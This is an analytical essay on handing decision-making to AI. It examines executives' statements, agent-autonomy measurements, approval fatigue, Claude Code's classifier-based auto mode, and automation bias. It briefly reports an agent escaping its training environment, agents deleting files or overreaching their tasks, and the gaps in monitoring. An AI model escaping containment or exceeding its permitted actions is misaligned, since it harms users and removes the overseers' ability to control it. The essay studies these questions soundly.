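Ball turned the argument about control into a public quarrel in October 2026, when he attacked what he called the industry's "silent consensus" in a lecture at Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that researchers largely expect AI to exceed human abilities and so to become better suited to running companies and governing bodies. He said they agree on this because they think it inevitable, whether or not they think it good. Ball turned the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which appeared on OpenAI's website on 18 November, again as a statement of his own views.

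Ball's main evidence against the consensus was the labour market. Someone who held the consensus view five or ten years ago, if told what AI can now do, would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of rapid displacement, but weaker evidence about the long run, because companies may take years to reorganise around a technology and still do so eventually. Ball accepted that he could be wrong, and said that if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones, many foundations of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

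Ball is one of the strongest critics of handing society to AI, but he called AIs that act as independent economic agents "probably inevitable" in an interview (Berruezo, 2026, *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*). He argued that the law should stop them from owning property or changing the physical world on their own.

At a *New York Times* event in November, Altman called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). On 22 November, after an Anthropic employee announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Claude, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026), Wang also found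 it hard to imagine people keeping control over AI that improves itself without constraint, or AI a thousand times smarter than they are. He accused the industry of lazy thinking in treating superintelligence as inevitable.

Altman and Wang did not name Anthropic, but Axios did on 25 November. Its article *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Unnamed sources described a consensus among some employees that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that Amodei had often argued in public for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

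Mills reports that supporters of handing decisions to AI point to self-driving cars. They argue that once the figures show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, and that it would likewise be irrational or even unethical to refuse AI that is better at curing disease or preventing disasters. The argument works for driving because nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better, and anyone can count them. It doesn't extend to questions such as how to divide a country's income, because people disagree about what a better answer would be, so no record of past success could show that AI should decide.

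### Amodei's reply

Amodei replied the same day and called the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will "absurd". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling the idea of handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", the same phrase Altman used. Amodei compared it to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently. He distinguished this from AI that drives a car, designs a cancer drug or writes a whole program, about which he said his views were mixed. He said such automation would often be desirable and save many lives, but some uses might have to slow down or stop, to protect jobs or to keep AI from developing more powerful AI too independently.

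The distinction is useful, but several of Amodei's earlier remarks, which Mills collected, don't fit clearly on either side of it. In February he said that society would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI, which could mean a large number of separate tasks. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead scientific projects and order people around, which isn't government. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people. This would be governing by almost any definition. But he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. The Straits Times notes that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

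Amodei in turn accused rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without "actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Constantin reports that Suleyman agreed with him about the slogans. Anyone can check the accusation by comparing products, and it fits the rivals' own documents, in which they promise control and leave room for systems that act. If it is right, the companies disagreed much less in November than the headlines suggested. They all want to automate more work, and none of their leaders has publicly asked for government by AI.

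### How much the statements reveal

All of these people had incentives to say what they did. Anthropic had gone public a week before Amodei's reply, and its share price fell below its opening level that day. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately worried that talk of handing over decisions was feeding a public backlash. OpenAI and Meta compete with Anthropic and could gain from making it look extreme. Under those conditions, a promise to keep people in control is easy to make and is poor evidence of what a company will do. Amodei's earlier remarks about life-critical decisions are somewhat better evidence of his views, because he had little to gain by making them.

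Critics disagree about whether to believe Amodei's reply. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), finds it consistent with Amodei's other public statements and considers the Axios framing uncharitable. He points out that some decision-making power already goes to AI whenever someone leaves Claude to write a program. Williams, in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), argues that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. They may both be right, since a chief executive can hold a consistent view that many of his employees don't share.

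Employees' views are harder to find out. Mills mentions an old Anthropic slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", but the slide may reflect only its maker's view. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with an unnamed employee of a large AI company, who expected an AI, hopefully a kind one, to rule everyone. He said he would prefer a different outcome but saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of people in AI safety support a handover. Teslo based this estimate on impressions rather than a survey, and had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before writing the essay.

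The unnamed employee's answer also shows why knowing someone's intentions may not help much, since he is helping to build something whose result he doesn't want. Mowshowitz quotes a possible explanation from an OpenAI employee who posts as roon. It is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, roon wrote, but betting on the future of machines has been the best predictor of success for decades, and organisations end up "giving more of oneself to it" whatever their original goal. If that is true, a company that sold only tools would lose to companies whose AI did the work. This is one person's opinion on social media, and OpenAI's official statements don't endorse it.

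Mowshowitz complains that AI companies reject a handover of control to AI but have no other plan. He discusses Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who wants people to keep control by using well-behaved AI systems to monitor the others and stay ahead of them. Barak's approach would need a cap on the speed of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one. Even if it worked, it would keep people in charge by making some AI systems more autonomous, because those systems would have to watch and respond faster than people can. Mowshowitz thinks the only better option is not to build superintelligence.

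OpenAI's promise in its post of 30 November is also so vague that it would be difficult to break. OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Its charter is more definite. In it, OpenAI commits to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. But OpenAI would decide which projects qualify and when one is close enough, and would work out the details case by case. The company has shown that it will delay some work for safety. It says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from the closed environment where it was training. But it was deciding only when to continue with such agents, and it is still working towards its automated researcher.

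Outsiders could hold a company to Microsoft's draft more easily, because it describes behaviour. Once Microsoft has trained a model on the final version, they could give the model a bill that it can pay only by splitting the payment in two, and check whether it leaves the bill unpaid.

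## What developers build, measure and pay for

Amodei accused his rivals of calling AI "just a tool" without building anything different. Their products and budgets are a better test of that accusation than more statements.

The first widely used AI assistants mostly answered questions. ChatGPT and the search assistant Perplexity both appeared in 2022, and their developers later gave them the ability to act. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the marketing of "AI agents" as the next big advance began at the end of 2024. By mid-2025, 62% of respondents to a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites this survey but warns that such figures are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. The 62% could also include organisations where only one employee was trying out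 an agent.

### Thirty agents on the market

Staufer and colleagues catalogued 30 agents on the market at the end of 2025. They started with 95 candidates, found with the help of language models, and kept those that met three sets of criteria. To count as an agent, a system had to be able to choose its own tools, use them at least three times without help and change things on a computer. It also had to be prominent, for example because people often searched for it or because its developer was worth at least $1 billion. Finally, ordinary customers had to be able to use it for general work without knowing how to program.

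Developers released 24 of the 30 products, or gave them major agentic features, in 2024 or 2025. This is partly because any list of current software will contain mostly recent releases and updates. But the older products on the list, such as ChatGPT, started as chatbots and became agents, and Staufer and colleagues describe no trend in the opposite direction.

They graded the products on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user is an operator at level 1 and only an observer at level 5.

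| Type of product | Number | Typical level | The user's part while it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1–3 | Replies after each set of actions |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4–5 | Approves a login or payment, or just waits |
| Business agents, during design | 13 | 1–2 | Chooses triggers, actions and limits |
| Business agents, once running | The same 13 | 3–5 | Often none, because an event such as a new email starts the agent |

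Not all products fit the typical levels. ChatGPT Agent is a chat product, but it ranges from level 2 to level 4. If a user asks it to buy shoes, it finds them by itself but asks for approval at the checkout. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, operates at levels 4 and 5 and does not ask for such approval once the user has started it.

HubSpot's business agents require approval for actions by default, but customers can set up agents that run in the background without it. The firm with the invoice system could therefore buy a product that waits for the clerk's approval and, with no programming, set it up to act without that approval.

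These grades describe what developers offer rather than how customers use it. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and demonstrations, ran no tests of their own, and graded the most capable version of each business agent that a customer could easily set up. Many customers probably use a more restricted version.

The Index partly supports Amodei's charge. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all sell business platforms whose agents can finish a task with no human involvement, and all three promise that people will stay in control. However, its list is a year old and also includes Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code.

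An index of agents can't show what share of AI work is autonomous. Products had to reach at least level 2 to qualify, which excluded chatbots without tools. The selection also excluded systems for a single field, such as AlphaFold and the Swedish mammography software. Each product counts once, whether it has 10,000 users or 100 million. The Index also leaves out the agents that AI companies use internally, which may be among the most autonomous.

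Usage records are better evidence. Anthropic sampled conversations on Claude.ai, its chat website, and found that just over half were "augmentation", in which the user learns something, gets feedback or works through a task with Claude. Where customers' own programs call the model directly, most use was automated. But automated use can still leave decisions to the user, who might have Claude write a letter and then decide whether to send it.

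### How much research agents finish alone

AI companies have more detailed records of their own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the research tasks the company's staff give them. The table shows the share completed without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

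| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they had learned to delegate only the tasks that agents do well, the rates would have risen even if the agents had not improved.

The rates also varied greatly by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. A non-autonomous system could do the monitoring just as well, by reporting a fault and leaving a researcher to decide whether to stop the run.

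"Unaided" means nobody intervened during the task. A researcher still chose the task and could reject the result. OpenAI said in September that people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that in November the company again called humans "still central to AI development".

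But researchers cannot follow most of what happens in between. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. At that ratio, a researcher would have about 25 hours of agents' work to follow in an eight-hour day, in addition to doing their own work.

Anthropic grades AI's role in the work instead of counting successes. It estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes a scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it needs no human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise.

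Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 types. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the grades. Claude led under 1% of the work in February. By August it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it, but none of the work had reached AL5.

An AI's grades for its own contribution are weak evidence, since both copies could share a bias. Anthropic also went public two months later, so it had a reason to want its technology to look advanced. The change since February is more informative than the 26%, because a constant bias would have affected February's figure too. However, a newer version of Claude might grade differently from an older one.

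The same article's figures on supervision are more useful for judging autonomy. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August. Software checked actions before the agents carried them out and blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 20,000. A second program reviewed finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which staff read about 50. If 1,000 employees had each approved one action a minute, eight hours a day for 22 working days, they would have approved about 11 million, or 1% of the total. So for nearly all of these decisions, Anthropic had at most a human on the loop.

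Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents such figures as a way for the public to see how fast AI is taking over its own development. Anthropic deserves credit for this, as few companies publish anything comparable. But OpenAI counts tasks finished without help, while Anthropic grades who did most of the work, so the 46% and 26% figures don't show which company relies more on its agents.

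### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures every company's models by their 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a 2025 paper by METR's researchers, introduced the measure. The researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, give the same tasks to the model, and fit a curve to its successes and failures. If a model completes 90% of the tasks that take people 15 minutes, 50% of those that take two hours and 10% of those that take 16 hours, its time horizon is two hours.

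The two hours are how long the tasks take people, and the model may finish them in minutes. Descriptions of the measure often confuse the two times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that Claude Mythos Preview "could work for 'at least' 16 hours", but by METR's definition the figure refers to tasks that would take a person that long.

Horizons have grown so fast that METR has struggled to measure them. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the measure's creators. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks used in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. METR could therefore say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and that this was near the limit of what it could measure without new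 tasks.

In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Time horizons on the earlier plot doubled every four months. At that rate, a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes would grow eightfold in a year, to nearly 39 hours.

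Equal increases on this scale don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took two minutes, but beyond half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The recent gains are all in the harder range, which if anything makes them more impressive.

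The models did much worse when the task required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

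People still decide what to research, partly because AI does it badly. They may hand those decisions over to AI as it gets better at making them.

METR's time horizon measures what a model can do alone, not what it is permitted to do, so a developer who trains for a longer horizon is training the model to work without help. It is harder to establish how much this speeds up research overall. METR staff with unusual access to Anthropic concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there, according to Newsroom America. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check the conclusion.

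### Why research favours automation

The economist Gabriel Unger and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argue that this emphasis on AI working alone is a choice. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), they accept that automation is sometimes good but say that too much AI research aims at it. They blame this partly on economic incentives and partly on the culture of computer science, which they think treats automation as AI's natural direction. Others in the field had complained of this before. The talk *Agency + Automation* criticised the long-standing focus on purely automated methods for neglecting systems that improve people's intellectual work instead of replacing it.

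Unger and Narayanan's main example is that researchers usually score only an AI system's final output, which gives developers little reason to make the earlier steps understandable. Training data also lacks the steps that led to the finished work. A model trained on a thousand finished Renaissance paintings, with no record of the sketches and revisions, may produce a new painting but can't take a person through the process.

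Software is an exception, because public code repositories record how programmers built and changed their programs. Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding agents produced only binary code. Programmers could use or reject this code but couldn't read or edit it, and such agents would replace them rather than help them. Unger and Narayanan think most other professions are in roughly this position today.

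They propose "white box" agents that would show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they work. They also want agents to respond fast enough for a real exchange, since a 20-minute wait after every question would lead users to delegate work rather than discuss it.

White box agents would answer part of Yudkowsky's objection to tool AI, that people would end up approving plans they couldn't follow. A clerk who can see that the invoice system read €14,500 from a smudged line is much more likely to catch the error. But showing the steps doesn't ensure that the clerk makes the decision, since an agent could explain every payment clearly and still make it without asking. Data on how people work could also be used to automate that work, and Unger and Narayanan note that companies are already collecting it for that purpose.

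The claim about culture is plausible but difficult to separate from the economic one. Researchers may score final outputs out of habit, because customers pay for finished work, or because testing AI alone is cheaper than recruiting volunteers to work with it for many hours.

Such tests are possible, though. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot, randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a program that trains AI. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot measured the gain from a better assistant rather than from having one at all, but it scored the person and the model together. If developers competed on scores like this, they would have a reason to make their models better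 at helping people.

### Firms that build for collaboration

Unger and Narayanan say that a small but growing number of businesses are turning to collaboration after automation disappointed them. A few start-ups have aimed for collaboration from the beginning. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, said at its launch in 2025 that it wanted to build AI that works with people rather than focus only on full autonomy, which leaves room for autonomous products as well.

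Most collaborative AI comes from companies that also sell agents. In their ordinary chat modes, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT carry out one set of actions, then wait for the user's next message. Staufer and colleagues also found three coding agents that ask for confirmation before sensitive steps, such as changing a file or running a command. So developers are building systems that leave decisions with people, but usually as one setting of a product that also has more autonomous ones. The same ChatGPT window can offer a level 1 conversation and an agent that acts on websites. Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not foresee which requests will lead to real actions.

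OpenAI's researchers seem to value coding agents highly. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the most advanced ones. People often exaggerate in such surveys because they don't have to follow through, but even half of that would be a large sacrifice. The survey didn't measure what they would give up to keep agents that act without approval instead of equally capable ones that wait for it.

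### LawZero's budget

LawZero started in June 2025 with nearly $30 million. In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments committed much more. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that it had secured C$300 million, a little over US$200 million, though LawZero described the commitment as "up to" that amount. LawZero plans to hire more researchers internationally, open an office in Berlin and build up computing capacity in Canada. Many of its current researchers have links to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio also founded.

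These sums are small compared with the resources a leading developer uses. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Over a quarter with 65 working days, that comes to about $156,000 and $1.5 million per researcher. LawZero's launch funding would have paid for one quarter of agent use by about 190 researchers at the median rate, or 20 at the higher rate. The full government commitment would pay for about 140 at the higher rate. OpenAI's costs are probably below its list prices, but these figures leave out salaries and the computing power that trains its models and serves its customers.

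The gap shows how little money goes to an organisation set up to build AI without goals of its own, compared with one trying to automate research. It doesn't show which approach would work better with the same funding. It also doesn't measure all spending on non-autonomous AI, because OpenAI's budget also pays for a chatbot that many people use only to ask questions, and hospitals and drug companies buy narrow tools with their own money.

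If LawZero's planned guardrail for other AI systems works, companies could have a stronger reason to let their agents act without asking for approval, so the government money isn't a sign of opposition to agents either.

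## Why users stop approving each step

An agent that asks permission before every action can still end up acting alone if its users stop reading the requests. They have a practical reason to stop, because approving the agent's work can easily take longer than the work itself.

### The cost of approving every action

Suppose an agent needs 200 actions to finish a job. Each action takes the agent 3 seconds, and the user spends 15 seconds reading and approving it. The agent works for 10 minutes and the user for 50, so the job takes an hour. A new model that is ten times as fast would cut the agent's time to one minute, but the job would still take 51 minutes.

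Dropping approval would have cut the original job from 60 minutes to 10, making it six times as fast. With the faster machine, dropping approval cuts the job from 51 minutes to one, making it 51 times as fast. As machines get faster, approval takes up a larger share of the total time, even though the user is no slower than before.

Approving actions in batches saves some of this time. Suppose the user spends 10 of the 15 seconds putting other work aside and remembering what the agent was doing, and 5 reading the request. A batch of 20 actions then takes 10 + 20 × 5 = 110 seconds to review, and the ten batches take about 18 minutes. The user still reads every request as carefully as before.

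| What the user approves | Total time | Total with a machine ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | 60 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Batches of 20 actions | About 28 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Nothing | 10 minutes | 1 minute |

An agent often can't list its actions in advance for the user to approve, because it chooses each one based on the result of the last. It can instead work on a copy of a program's code and let the user approve all the changes together, or prepare a week's payments for a clerk to release. Neither method helps if the agent has to email a supplier and wait for the reply before it can choose the next step.

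Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. At 200 approvals an hour, the average user would approve 4,000 steps a week.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes approval fatigue, people's tendency to stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests, and by August its figure was 97%. These rates don't prove that anyone was careless, because most commands are harmless.

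For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee called reading every request "exhausting", and another complained of having to click something every 10 seconds. The percentages may not hold for all programmers, because the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and social media. People also tend to overstate how careful they are.

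The respondents relaxed more about some actions than others. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to change or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 56% said they would never give an agent full administrative control of a computer.

The design of agents makes careful approval harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goal while also judging whether each step is accurate and safe and what it might lead to. Developers mostly measure success by speed, accuracy and the amount of work done, and treat oversight as a separate matter. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed the user a command but not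 what it would do to the files. The study covered only cases that went wrong, so these numbers don't show how often automatic approval causes damage.

### Interrupting instead of approving

People who stop approving each action may still be watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

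Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic concludes that users change how they oversee agents as they gain experience. New users check each action before the agent takes it, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. A survey by Salerno and colleagues gives this some support. In it, 69% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 52% said they check the result once the agent has finished.

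However, a higher interruption rate is weak evidence of vigilance. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32%. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The rates also cover all sessions, so the people who turned off approval may not be the ones interrupting. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up after 20.

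Either way, the human has moved from in the loop to on the loop, and the agent has become more autonomous. How much protection this removes depends largely on whether the user can undo a mistake. A programmer who interrupts after a bad edit can restore the old version, but the clerk with the invoice system can't simply reverse a payment.

Anthropic accepts that software is unusually easy to supervise this way, since people can test and review it before release. But it argues against rules requiring people to approve every action, saying they would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

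Interrupting also gets harder as agents work for longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat. If each action took 3 seconds, a 45-minute turn would contain 900 actions.

Oversight was also less common on complex tasks. When customers' own programs used Claude, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude estimated these figures and sometimes counted human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

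### Automatic approval as the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode by default. In this mode, a second AI model, the classifier, checks Claude's actions and blocks any that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Claude then looks for another way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

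Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, though users can still choose manual approval.

Many people had stopped approving actions long before this. In June, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off, and 62% of users had at some point turned them off or told the program not to ask again about commands. Switching from no requests to auto mode adds a check.

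Anthropic's best evidence for the new default is an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Of these commands, the testers refused 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers also refused fewer as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. In the 200-action job, the user would reach 50 requests a quarter of the way through.

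The people and the classifier judged the same commands, which makes the comparison fair in one important respect. The comparison also suggests that a tired person adds very little to the classifier. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%.

The setting was artificial, though. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than people at work. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not that the test was about dangerous commands.

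The 89% should also be read alongside the share of safe commands the classifier wrongly blocks, since a classifier that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic had reported that in real use an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of safe actions and missed 17% of those it should have stopped. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of that version on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, pointed out that even in Anthropic's own experiment, 11% of the dangerous commands would have got through.

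People can do better than 13.6%. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Those who reviewed every action refused 142 of the 238 requests that went beyond the agent's task, or 60%. Supervising the agent was their whole job, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding work done, which may explain much of the difference.

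The same experiment also tested having people write standing rules in advance instead of approving each action. Among the first 94 participants, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval, although only 16 people wrote rules. According to Salerno and colleagues, participants set most of their rules to "ask", so the decisions came back to them as requests. Participants then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

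Anthropic's other comparison comes from real use and is much less convincing. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June that its safety systems had already flagged, all from users who had agreed to share their data. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

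These groups were less comparable than the two sides of the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have differed in skill and in the work they were doing. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and the announcement doesn't give the flagging rate for either mode, so nobody outside the company can tell which was safer overall. For example, if the safety systems flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 automatic ones, about six manual sessions and about seven automatic ones per 100,000 would be seriously harmful, which would reverse the ranking.

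The experiment alone is good evidence that the classifier stops more dangerous commands than a bored person does, and the new default probably protects most users better from such accidents. Anthropic also had commercial reasons for the change. It says that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though those customers may have been more productive already. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For everything else, auto mode makes the agent more autonomous, because no person approves the actions the classifier allows.

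Claude Code's users do seem to pay attention to bigger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of these rejections may be about taste rather than danger, but they suggest people are reading the plans. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during a task rather than only at the end. A developer who wanted to keep people involved could therefore have the agent ask fewer, larger questions. The user would decide what the agent was going to do, though the agent would still choose most of the steps.

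### When advice becomes authority

A system that never acts can also end up making the decisions. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, argue that even if people formally decide whether to follow an oracle, they may lack the time, motivation or confidence to check its advice. One of their examples is APACHE, a computer system that advises doctors. They cite an earlier warning that doctors who come to trust APACHE may start following its recommendations automatically and find them increasingly hard to challenge, until the system in effect decides treatment. The paper offers no evidence that this prediction had come true.

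They also suggest that people may defer to avoid blame. Officials often follow procedures to the letter because they could be criticised if their own judgement proved wrong, and a computer's recommendation could protect them even better. A doctor who makes a mistake will find it easier to defend following the computer than overruling it. In another of their examples, robots show soldiers where enemy snipers are hiding. If the soldiers always shoot where the robot points, their approval is already a formality, and arming the robot would remove only that.

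Recent experiments show how readily people defer to AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each person got six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a later experiment, people with AI answered 10% correctly and people without it 28%, yet average confidence was 76 with AI and 30 without.

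Financial incentives helped only a little. When a correct answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one cost 10 cents, people with access to AI still declined only 2% of the questions and got 17% right. Declining cost nothing, so they would have done better on average by declining every question. These experiments are strong evidence that people will follow bad advice, but film trivia is a poor guide to how people behave in their own profession.

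Doctors also defer to AI recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the errors lowered scores on the other three cases by about 28 points. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT, according to the medical publication NEJM Clinician.

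Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, so the study measures how much a wrong suggestion reduces accuracy, not how often one occurs.

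Deferring can also be sensible. If a doctor is right in 80% of cases and a system in 95%, the doctor will make a quarter as many mistakes by always following the system. In the Swedish screening trial, AI support helped radiologists find more cancers. The more accurate the advice, the less reason users have to check it, so a very good advisory system may end up making the decisions even if all its users behave reasonably.

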